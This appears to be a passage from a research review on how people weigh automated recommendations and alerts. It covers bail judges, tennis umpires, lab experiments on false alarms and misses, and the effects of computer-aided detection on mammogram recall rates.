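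The mock jurors offered little protection of this kind. When the AI failed to find the bleed, the share siding with the patient was only 6 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). In the cancer case, the difference was under 2 points. The jurors became noticeably more lenient only when they also learned that the AI was wrong just 1% of the time when it cleared a case.

An earlier experiment seems to show that following an AI's advice protects doctors more than this. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who harmed a patient by accepting or rejecting an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. When the AI advised the standard dose, participants rated the doctor's decision 5.77 out of 7 for reasonableness if the doctor accepted the advice and 3.87 if the doctor rejected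 it, on a scale starting at 1. But the experiment had no version without AI, so the gap may reflect protection for doctors who follow advice, punishment for those who don't, or both. When the AI advised an unusual dose, participants also rated accepting the advice as more reasonable (5.09) than rejecting it (4.55), although the gap was smaller.

The best evidence on how professionals respond comes from Kentucky's bail judges. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and, if the subject came up, gave an algorithm's rating (low, moderate or high) of the risk that the defendant would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. It made no recommendation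 for high-risk defendants, and the rating method didn't change. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Requiring money bail is the cautious choice here, so the recommendation works like an AI clearing a case. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants.

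The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which had been optional, so some of the rise may be due to judges hearing a rating for the first time. To account for this, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk, before and after the law. Albright adjusted for the cases in which judges had previously gone without a rating (about 20%, by Albright's estimate) and found that the recommendation itself raised the share of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, on a base of 16%. Albright also looked at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. A "low" rating could hardly have surprised the judge in those cases, yet the share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

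### Changed beliefs or changed costs?

Albright argues that judges already had the predictions, so a recommendation based on them should have changed nothing if it worked only through beliefs. But the recommendation could still have changed how judges weighed release against detention in several ways. Judges may have felt safer because they could blame the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime, or they may have wanted to avoid giving a reason. They may also have taken the law as a statement of how much detention ought to count, which would change their view of the right threshold as well as their exposure to blame. Albright writes only that the results are "consistent with" reduced liability. The data from before the law cover less than three months and don't record what the officers told the judges.

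Most changes of this kind are even harder to interpret. Albright cites a study by Hausman in which US immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, but the software's predictions changed at the same time.

Elections provide suggestive evidence that a flag makes it riskier to say no. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and soon returned to normal afterwards. Changed beliefs about the algorithm are an unlikely explanation, because an approaching election gives judges no obvious reason to think it has become more accurate. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely moved, which suggests that the extra detentions prevented little of it.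 But an election probably makes every release that goes wrong more damaging to a judge, whether or not the algorithm advised against it, so the extra detentions may not reflect a special penalty for rejecting a flag.

Tennis umpires provide a cleaner case in one respect, because they make their calls before seeing the machine's. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) compares their decisions before and after tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system that can publicly overrule a call. The share of balls near the line that umpires called "in" rose from 42.8% to 49.0%. They made fewer mistakes about balls that landed in and more about balls that landed out. Since Hawk-Eye couldn't have informed the original call, the most likely explanation is that it made wrongly calling a ball out more embarrassing than wrongly calling it in. However, the comparison is between different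 years of tournaments, and umpires may also have learned from being corrected.

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) had 450 freelance workers categorise images, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would be offered better-paid work. Almog kept the AI's information the same and randomly varied what the evaluator could see. When the evaluator could see only accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, they did so in 26.2%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

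So being watched made these workers less willing to follow the AI, apparently because they feared that agreeing too often would make them look unsure of their own judgment. This fear had some basis, since when Almog later had workers rate one another, they penalised three adopted recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer. A stored flag could therefore push a radiologist to recall the woman in case of a lawsuit, or to reject the flag so as not to seem dependent on the software. Fear of a lawsuit may well be the stronger motive when someone risks missing a cancer, which nobody in Almog's experiment did.

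## Do people in experiments respond to flags and silence as the theory says?

Laboratory experiments mostly leave out blame and lawsuits, so they show how people respond to a flag or a clear as evidence about the case. Most test Joachim Meyer's prediction that compliance with flags depends only on the PPV, which false alarms lower, and that reliance on clears depends only on the NPV, which misses lower.

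### Drone pilots and gauge watchers

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures, while an aide sounded an alert whenever it detected a failure. With the less reliable aides, participants did worse at monitoring the gauges when the aide was prone to false alarms, and worse at their other tasks when it was prone to misses. This fits Meyer's prediction, since people who distrust an alert respond to it poorly, while people who distrust silence keep checking the gauges and neglect their other work.

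A version of the task with eye tracking gave a less clear result. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, paid 39 student pilots $9 an hour and exposed them to ten failures. A false-alarm-prone aid raised three false alarms and missed one failure, while a miss-prone aid missed three failures and raised one false alarm. While inspecting a target, pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert from the false-alarm-prone aid and 4 seconds after one from the miss-prone aid. During these busy periods, they caught 42% of failures with the false-alarm-prone aid and 58% with the miss-prone aid. Pilots without any aid caught 92%.

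Misses reduced pilots' reliance on the aide, as expected. Pilots whose aide was prone to misses spent 18.6% of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 5.7% for pilots with a perfect aide. But pilots whose aide was prone to false alarms spent 11.3%, almost as much as those with no aide (13.0%), although their aide had missed only one failure. These figures rest on about four aide errors per pilot.

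Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave people many more errors to learn from. Thirty-two students, about eight in each condition, kept a cursor on a moving target while checking whether a gauge had left its safe range. They earned $9 an hour plus performance bonuses and were told to give both tasks equal priority. The gauge failed in 40 of 80 trials. One aide caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, so its PPV was 56% and its NPV 100%. Another raised no false alarms but caught only eight failures, so its PPV was 100% and its NPV 56%. Students knew which kind of error to expect.

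| | No aide | Perfect aide | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a correct flag | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreed with a correct flag | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a false flag | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with a correct clear | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
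| Agreed with a mistaken clear | – | – | – | 5% |

Misses did not visibly reduce compliance, since students responded to correct flags from the miss-prone aide as quickly as to those from the perfect one. Students whose aide was prone to false alarms took four times as long to respond. They also tracked the target less accurately before any alert had sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with about 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aide or none. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance.

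That reduction appears in where students directed their attention rather than in what they decided. When the aide prone to false alarms was silent, students agreed with it 92% of the time, almost the same rate as with the perfect aide, though each student saw only eight such trials. Dixon and colleagues also found no significant change in the overall criterion, but with groups of eight they could easily have missed a moderate one. Response times and discrimination clearly changed, but the evidence on the criterion is weak.

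The poor tracking may also have a cause other than distrust of silence. The aide sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so a student might sensibly look at the gauge before the next alert, to be ready to judge it. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that these students were slower, not faster. They also suggest that the frequent alerts were distracting, or that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower trust in everything the aide does.

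### Measuring the threshold itself

According to Wiczorek and colleagues, Rice and McCarley's *Effects of response bias and judgment framing* (2011) found the same asymmetry in a target-detection task, where false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance but misses lowered only reliance. Rice and McCarley also favoured noticeability as the explanation. Wiczorek and colleagues objected that both experiments used aides with a perfect PPV or a perfect NPV, and that people may treat an aide that never makes one kind of error as a special case.

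They therefore tested aides that made both kinds of error, and measured compliance and reliance as shifts in the criterion c. Sixty students saw blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and decided whether each grid contained a 3. Half of the grids did. Students gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, and points counted as tickets in a cash lottery. Some students had an aide with a PPV of 90% and an NPV of either 75% or 95%. Others had an aide with an NPV of 90% and a PPV of either 75% or 95%.

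Changing the NPV had no detectable effect on compliance, as Meyer predicted, but changing the PPV affected reliance (p = 0.004). With a PPV of 95%, students required more evidence after a clear than they did without an aide. With a PPV of 75%, they showed no reliance, although the clears were right 90% of the time in both groups. An ideal user with a d′ of 1, about what these students managed alone, would have raised c by 2.2 after a clear from either aide. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reports the same pattern for response times as well as thresholds, but not for people's subjective estimates.

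Wiczorek and colleagues suggest this happens because people fear misses more than false alarms and stop trusting a clear as soon as they have any reason to doubt the aide. A general loss of confidence in a less accurate aide can't fully explain it, because raising the NPV from 75% to 95% improved overall accuracy as much as raising the PPV did, from about 81% to 92%, but left compliance unchanged. Noticeability is not a good explanation either, because every trial showed a red or green cue and ended with feedback, so misses were as visible as false alarms.

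Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tried to test this by changing the story around the same task. They told some of their 72 students that the task was screening for cancer with an alarm system, and others that it was sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. In both versions, a correct answer gained 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, and students could spend 2 points on a second look at the image. A second look was worth taking if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

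With an aide prone to false alarms (PPV 60%, NPV 80%), students in the cancer version often re-checked both flags and clears, while students in the tissue version re-checked less than any other group. The mention of cancer may not have been the only cause of this difference, because the cancer version also used red and green cues instead of two shades of blue. The version made little difference to students whose aide was balanced or prone to misses. Across all conditions, students re-checked clears more often than flags, even when both were right 80% of the time. This supports the idea that people fear misses even when the payoffs don't justify it, though re-checking is a milder response than escalating.

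The asymmetry doesn't always appear. In a simulated baggage-screening task, Bartlett and McCarley (2018), *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, found no general difference between the effects of false alarms and misses on accuracy or response times. People did report targets faster with a miss-prone aide, whose flags are more trustworthy. It is therefore safer to expect that false alarms weaken compliance than that they also make people distrust clears.

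### Crying wolf, or sensibly discounting a weak alarm

In these experiments, alert fatigue is called the *cry-wolf effect*. The drone pilots who took 16 seconds to look at their gauges seem to be an example. But even an ideal reviewer complies less with an aide tuned to flag more readily, and a busy person may be right to finish another task before checking an alert.

People can comply less with alerts and still perform better. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a tracking task while watching a cockpit display for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the aide made equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and in the next it made four false alarms for every miss. With simple yes-or-no alerts, this change lowered the aide's PPV from 78% to 72% and raised its NPV from 71% to 82%. Pilots complied less with the second aide, yet they judged conflicts more accurately and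 tracked better. Waiting may have helped, because it becomes easier to see whether two aircraft will come too close as they approach each other. Other differences between the two experiments could also have contributed.

People may also keep responding to every alarm if they lose almost nothing by checking. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, had 60 students operate a simulated mining drill, which earned 3 points a second, and occasionally switch screens to see whether a cart was full. Responding to a full cart earned 100 points, and responding to one that wasn't full lost 50. The researchers compared four aids with the same d′ of 2.32 but different settings, from a hit rate of 67% with 3% false alarms to a hit rate of 91% with 15% false alarms. Students checked after about 97% of alarms, and this rate didn't differ significantly between the aids.

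That is what a rational person would do. If a check takes two seconds, the person loses 6 points of drilling, so checking is worthwhile even if only one alarm in ten is real. Zuniga and colleagues attribute the result to how little people lose by checking. Their aides' alarms were also right more often than not, so the experiment doesn't show that people would keep checking a much less reliable alarm.

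Some of the harm in the gauge experiment is harder to call rational. Students with the aide prone to false alarms had a d′ of 2.04, compared with 3.03 for students with no aide. If they had only ignored a weak alarm, they should have done about as well as the students with no aide. Distraction, or the effort of checking so many alerts, could explain the gap without any lasting loss of trust.

To separate fatigue from rational discounting, an experimenter would have to vary people's history with an aide while keeping its present value the same. Suppose one group works through several hundred false alarms and another does not. Both then use the same aide, with the same PPV, base rate, payoffs and workload, and the experimenter tells them these figures. If people discount the alarm rationally, the two groups will respond equally often. If repeated false alarms wear people down, the group that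 worked through them will respond less often. An experimenter could also announce that the aide has improved, or raise the penalty for a miss. People who have been discounting rationally should respond more readily straight away, while tired or distrustful people should take longer to recover.

A third possibility is that people follow a poor rule called *probability matching*, which means responding to alarms about as often as the alarms are right. Bartlett and McCarley cite experiments by Bliss and colleagues in which people who couldn't inspect the raw data did this. If an alarm is right 60% of the time and both errors are equally bad, a rational person with no other evidence should always act on it. A person who matches probabilities will ignore 40% of the alarms, including 40% of the real ones. That would look like a cry-wolf effect without being caused by fatigue or a sensible weighing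 of costs.

### When one error costs more

When the payoffs become unequal, people tend to move their thresholds in the right direction, but not far enough. Researchers call this *sluggish beta*, after β, another measure of the criterion. Bartlett and McCarley describe it as a general tendency that also appears when the base rate changes, and cite an inspection experiment by Chi and Drury, among others.

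People who shift their criterion too little can decide as if misses were much less serious than they are. Suppose half of all cases are real problems, a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The reviewer should lower their criterion, c, from 0 to about −1.5. If they lower it only half as far, they decide as if a miss were just 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

In their 2018 baggage experiment, Bartlett and McCarley used a points system to encourage some people to report targets readily, others to demand strong evidence and others to stay neutral. They then gave each person an aide prone to either misses or false alarms. They found no tendency for people to agree more with an aide whose leaning matched their own. Making reviewers fear misses may therefore not be enough to make them comply with an aide tuned to avoid misses.

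### How far people fall short with a good aide

Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 experiments measured the shortfall. A total of 113 people judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, alone and with an aide that was right 93% of the time. The researchers told them how reliable the aide was and gave feedback after every answer. With orange counted as the signal, people in the first experiment had a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 14% on their own, and 90% and 10% with the aide. They would have done better by always copying the aide, which would have given them a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 7%.

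Across the three experiments, the aide raised people's d′ by 0.54, but it remained 0.69 below what an ideal user of the aide's yes-or-no answers could have reached. People did no better in two experiments where the aide also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. Gaining 5 points for each correct answer and losing 5 for each error did not clearly improve their performance either.

People's thresholds account for much of this. Their average threshold (c) was −0.54 after the aide answered "orange" and 0.60 after it answered "blue", while the ideal values were −1.19 and 1.19. They moved their threshold about half as far as they should have, roughly as if they believed the aide was right 77% of the time instead of 93%.

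Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) call this strategy a "sluggish contingent cutoff". On this account, people overrule the aide mainly when their own evidence is strong. But the 2017 data fit another explanation equally well. People may give in to the aide at random in some fixed share of disagreements, which varies widely from person to person. They would then be just as likely to overrule it when they are unsure as when their own evidence is strong. Bartlett and McCarley find the sluggish cutoff more plausible, mainly because the alternative requires people to have no common tendency.

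If reviewers adjust their thresholds only half as much as they should, the effect of a generously tuned aide on total escalations could reverse. Take aide B from the earlier example, with 10,000 cases, a base rate of 2% and a cost ratio of 20. Suppose each reviewer starts from the ideal unaided threshold but moves it only half as far as they should after a flag or a clear.

| | No aide | Aide B, ideal adjustment | Aide B, half the adjustment |
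|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker reviewer (d′ = 1): escalated | 866 | 1,335 | 738 |
| of which real problems | 69 | 147 | 109 |
| Stronger reviewer (d′ = 2): escalated | 865 | 751 | 639 |
| of which real problems | 142 | 168 | 156 |

With half the adjustment, the weaker reviewer would escalate 15% fewer cases than without an aide, instead of about 50% more. Half-hearted compliance removes about 580 false alarms among flagged cases, while half-hearted reliance adds only about 20 among cleared ones. The reviewer still does much better than without an aide, finding 40 more real problems with fewer escalations. (The dots experiments had equal costs and equal numbers of both colours, so the shortfall may be different when problems are rare and misses are expensive.)

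Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues varied the reliability of the aide and the difficulty of the task among 127 people, and performance fell furthest short of ideal with the most reliable aide and with the hardest task. People evidently don't rely on an aide more when they have more to gain from it. But when a poor aide helps them little, they may not be making a mistake. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aides that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's discrimination, but one that was right 60% of the time did not.

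### Recent experiments with AI advice

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested whether showing an aide's confidence helps. Graduate students searched X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which appeared in 30% of the images. They worked with both a binary alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and a likelihood alarm, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. The aide's accuracy was 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on the group.

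With the binary alarm, d′ rose with the aide's accuracy and exceeded the aide's own d′ at all three levels, by about 70%, 41% and 11% from the least to the most accurate aide. With the likelihood alarm, d′ rose between the first two levels, then fell to 1.87 with the most accurate aide, below that aide's own d′ of 2.56. The effect of alarm type depended significantly on the aide's accuracy (p = 0.007), and Zhou recommends likelihood alarms for less accurate aides and binary alarms for more accurate ones.

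Eighteen students, six at each level of accuracy, are weak evidence for that conclusion. One or two unusual students could have produced the drop at 90%. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aide, which makes the remaining students look better compared with the aide. The experiment had no unaided condition and Zhou doesn't report c, so we can't tell whether either alarm made students more willing to call a bag dangerous.

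*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses d′ differently, to measure how well people tell good advice from bad. It looks at cases in which a person's first judgment disagrees with the AI's recommendation, and counts accepting correct advice as a "hit" and accepting incorrect advice as a "false alarm". A low criterion on this measure means readiness to accept any advice, including advice not to escalate, so it is not an escalation threshold.

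Benk and Miller measured people's threshold for saying that something is present. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme, such as a category linking some of the words, was among them. One group worked without AI. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group used a "hypothesis-driven" system, which let them explore the evidence but made no recommendation. GPT-4 generated the AI's output, which the researchers calibrated to be right 70% of the time. Each person judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without.

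Recommendations made people more willing to say that the theme was present. Compared with the group without AI, c was lower by 0.19 with a plain recommendation, by 0.34 with an explanation added and by 0.21 with the exploration tools added. The type of support had no significant overall effect on d′ or accuracy. If the stronger reviewer in the running example lowered c by 0.19 on every case, escalations would rise from 865 to about 1,175.

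The shift that Benk and Miller treat as a bias could have been an improvement. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present (c was about 1.16), so the recommendations moved them closer to a neutral threshold. Whether that was good depends on how often themes were present and how bad each kind of error was. Benk and Miller also calculated c over all cases together, so their results don't show how much people moved after a "yes" and how much after a "no".

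The hypothesis-driven system lowered c by 0.09, which was not significantly different from no AI (p = 0.137), while a plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19. The paper contrasts the two kinds of support, but they may not differ at all, because the gap is only 0.10 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. People also took longer with the hypothesis-driven system, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

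Benk and Miller add that expertise does not protect people from this shift, because participants who knew more about the task discriminated better but had similar thresholds. The participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of word puzzles. To test whether experts resist the shift, researchers would have to compare how far a recommendation moves experts' and novices' thresholds, not just their average thresholds.

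## What did the first generation of computer-aided detection do to mammogram recalls?

Long before modern AI, radiologists used software tuned to flag generously. *Computer-aided detection* (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a human reader. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first system for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes a group of American clinics where the share of screening mammograms that were digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

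### Many marks, and a rule about when to look at them

In the early systems, a scanner digitized the X-ray film. Software then searched the image for masses and microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that sometimes accompany an early cancer. The radiologist received a printout or screen image with each suspicious spot marked.

The software marked many spots that were not cancer. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites an evaluation in which ImageChecker, the most popular system, caught about 90% of cancers but placed an average of 2.06 marks on each woman's images. Screening detects cancer in only four or five of every thousand women. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised that number by a fifth, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false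 marks for each extra cancer detected.

Makers accepted this because they designed CAD to prevent oversights and left the radiologist to dismiss the false marks.

The FDA also required radiologists to interpret the images before seeing any marks. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) explains that they must not drop a finding because the software failed to mark it. Radiologists may therefore comply with marks but not rely on their absence. If they follow this rule, CAD can add recalls but never remove one, and they can't use the reassurance that an unmarked image could offer when the software is tuned to mark generously.

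### Nineteen radiologists and 31 missed cancers

Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, tested CAD on *interval cancers*, which screening had missed and which came to light before the next screen. They combined 31 mammograms that radiologists in Florence had passed as negative, from women who developed cancer within the next two years, with 89 from women who had stayed free of cancer. Nineteen radiologists read all 120 cases without help, then again one or two weeks later with a printout of CAD's marks.

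The software marked 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases. Even if it had marked every cancer, cancer cases would have been only 1.2 times as likely as cancer-free ones to have a mark, so a radiologist could learn almost nothing about whether a woman had cancer from the presence of a mark alone. A mark could help only by drawing the radiologist's attention to the right spot. The software marked the right spot in 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers considered clearly visible, but in only 5 of the 20 with faint signs.

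| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers identified (589 readings) | 190 (32.2%) | 248 (42.1%) |
| Cancer-free cases recalled (1,691 readings) | 287 (16.9%) | 405 (23.9%) |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The last two rows are a calculation from the pooled readings, which Ciatto and colleagues did not make. Discrimination (d′) hardly changed with CAD, but the radiologists needed much less evidence to recall a woman. If they had kept their unaided d′ and only become readier to recall, until they were recalling 23.9% of cancer-free cases, they would have identified 41.6% of the cancers, almost exactly the share they identified with CAD.

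Pooling treats 19 people with different cut-offs as one and mixes clear cancers with faint ones, but separating the cancers gives much the same result. For the clear cancers, d′ goes from 0.96 to 1.03. For the faint ones, it goes from 0.19 to 0.20, which is barely better than recalling women at random.

The scoring is a bigger problem because it could not show a fall in recalls. In keeping with the intended use of CAD, Ciatto and colleagues counted every case that a radiologist had recalled without help as a recall with CAD too, whatever the radiologist decided the second time. A second reading scored this way could lower c even without any software, because people are inconsistent and the method keeps every recall from both readings.

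They also simulated double reading by pairing the radiologists' unaided readings and counting a recall if either radiologist had recalled the woman. The pairs identified 46.1% of cancers and recalled 26.1% of cancer-free cases, giving a d′ of 0.54 and a threshold (c) of 0.37. Combining two people's recalls moved the threshold further than CAD did.

The scoring also hid a change in the opposite direction. The software left 16 cancers unmarked, and the radiologists made 304 readings of them in each session. They reported suspected cancer in 77 of those readings without CAD, but in only 31 with it. If these counts are comparable with the totals in the table, the radiologists' actual decisions in the second session identified at most 202 cancers, or 34%, instead of 248. Ciatto and colleagues don't report the matching figure for cancer-free cases, so we can't calculate c for those decisions.

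### When the software marks nothing

Alberdi and colleagues studied this kind of failure by following up a British trial in which 50 film readers had each judged 180 cases with and without ImageChecker. On average, the marks had made no significant difference to the readers' sensitivity or specificity. The trial contained few cancers that the software had missed, so the researchers assembled a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had failed to mark correctly. Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with CAD.

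Their sensitivity was so low that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD, to find out whether the cases were difficult. The table gives the share of correct decisions, which means recalling a cancer or not recalling a normal case.

| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place (11) | 66% | 53% |
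| Cancers left unmarked (9) | 46% | 21% |
| Normal cases with marks (12) | 87% | 92% |
| Normal cases without marks (18) | 88% | 94% |

Readers with CAD recalled fewer women of every kind, so they missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms. Weighted by the number of cases, these figures give a c of 0.34 without CAD and 0.71 with it, while d′ stays at about 1.6. (The paper's overall specificities differ slightly from those in the table and imply that discrimination also fell somewhat, but c still rises by about 0.3.) The threshold for recall therefore rose, the opposite of what happened in Florence.

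Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. Because the software was tuned to mark generously, the absence of a mark could be more informative than a mark. Readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully. They may also have noticed something ambiguous and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it, which is the use of CAD that the FDA's rule forbids. There is a hint of this second process in the trial data, where readers who had been unsure about a normal case without CAD tended to move closer to "no recall" with it.

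But the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the group without CAD only after seeing the results of the group with CAD. The group with CAD included 12 radiologists and one breast clinician, and the group without it included six radiologists and six breast clinicians. The readers with CAD may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The table gives some support for this, because they also recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, though that difference was not significant.

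However, a general reluctance can't easily explain the whole result. On the scale used for d′ and c, the readers with CAD were more reluctant by about 0.3 to 0.4 for each of the other four kinds of case, and by about 0.7 for unmarked cancers. Roughly half of the fall from 46% to 21% could therefore be a difference between the groups, and the rest seems specific to unmarked cancers. That estimate rests on nine unmarked cancers. Six experienced readers later judged that four of them, along with two of the wrongly marked cancers, were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. Excluding those six cancers, readers made correct decisions on unmarked cancers 54% of the time without CAD and 33% with it, still a significant difference.

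The unusually high share of software errors also matters. In each of the trial's three sets of cases, one or two of the unmarked cases were cancers and six to eleven were normal. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The researchers didn't tell the readers about the change, so that the readers would behave as they had in the trial. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had become more useful.

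These readers relied on the software as if it were still as good as they remembered. That may have been reasonable for the old cases, and in real screening an unmarked image is far less likely to contain a cancer than in this experiment. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens when an aid's sensitivity drops unnoticed than of how many cancers CAD caused radiologists to miss.

### Who gained and who lost

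A null result on average can hide effects that cancel out. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the British trial, in which the same 50 people had read every case with and without CAD, in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. Using the readings without CAD, they ranked the readers by how well each separated cancers from normal cases, and the 60 cancers by how many readers had missed them.

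With computer-aided detection, the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers rose by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), which is about 32 more correct recall decisions. The sensitivity of the six most discriminating readers fell by 14.5 points on the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7), which is about 13 fewer. The software gave less help on the difficult cancers, correctly marking only 4 of the 15, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones.

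The researchers chose these dividing lines after looking at the results, and the large loss comes from only six people. Those six were also selected for their unaided scores, which were probably partly luck, so they might have done worse at another reading even without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because a reader's overall discrimination was only weakly related to sensitivity. Still, the six recalled 40% of the difficult cancers without CAD, compared with 29% for everyone else, so regression to the mean could account for a good part of the 14.5-point fall.

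The average may also have shown no effect because readers ignored the marks. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports that, in a separate set of British screening films, readers were more likely to recall women whose images had marks, whether or not the women had cancer. But that could happen even if readers ignored the marks, as long as they and the software found the same images suspicious.

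*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) could separate these possibilities because it used data on how each reader in the trial had judged each spot with and without the marks. It examined 82 signs of cancer in the 45 cases that at least one reader had missed. Readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to call a sign suspicious with CAD than without it if the software had marked the sign correctly, and 3.7 points less likely if it had not. Readers were also 4.9 points more likely to call a harmless spot suspicious if it had a mark.

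So readers responded both to CAD's marks and to the absence of marks. About 13.5% of their recalls of women with cancer were for the wrong spot, and the number of wrong-spot recalls was the same with CAD as without it (196). A woman recalled for the wrong spot may still have her cancer found, but her recall is poor evidence that a reader saw the tumour.

### Recalls in everyday practice

In 2001 Freer and Ulissey published *Screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, a study of 12,860 patients at one community breast centre. Each radiologist read the mammogram, then reconsidered it after looking at the software's marks. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, and the number of cancers detected rose from 41 to 49, although radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

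These results are better than a lower threshold for recall would produce on its own. The roughly 154 additional recalls found eight cancers, or one for every 19 women, compared with one for every 20 among the original recalls. If CAD had only lowered the threshold, the extra women should have been the least suspicious cases and produced fewer cancers per recall.

Fenton and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in 2007 after examining 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had started using CAD between 1998 and 2002. They estimated that CAD caused 156 unnecessary recalls for each additional cancer diagnosis, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. They separately examined 107 radiologists who had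 worked both ways.

| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities, before CAD | 10.1% | 80.4% | 90.2% |
| Seven facilities, after CAD | 13.2% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Digital mammograms, without CAD | 9.1% | 87.3% | 91.4% |
| Digital mammograms, with CAD | 8.7% | 85.3% | 91.6% |
| The 107 radiologists, without CAD | – | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| The 107 radiologists, with CAD | – | 83.3% | 90.7% |

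The seven facilities show the same pattern as the Florence experiment, although no scoring rule forced their recalls to rise. Their d′ was 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 after it, while c fell from 0.22 to 0.07. But only 156 women with cancer attended after the change, so the rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, and the true d′ with CAD could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 2.4. Using data from all 43 facilities, Fenton and colleagues found that discrimination was significantly worse with CAD.

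In 2011 Fenton and colleagues published another study that included 25 facilities with CAD. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* summarises the result as more recalls, lower specificity and no gain in sensitivity.

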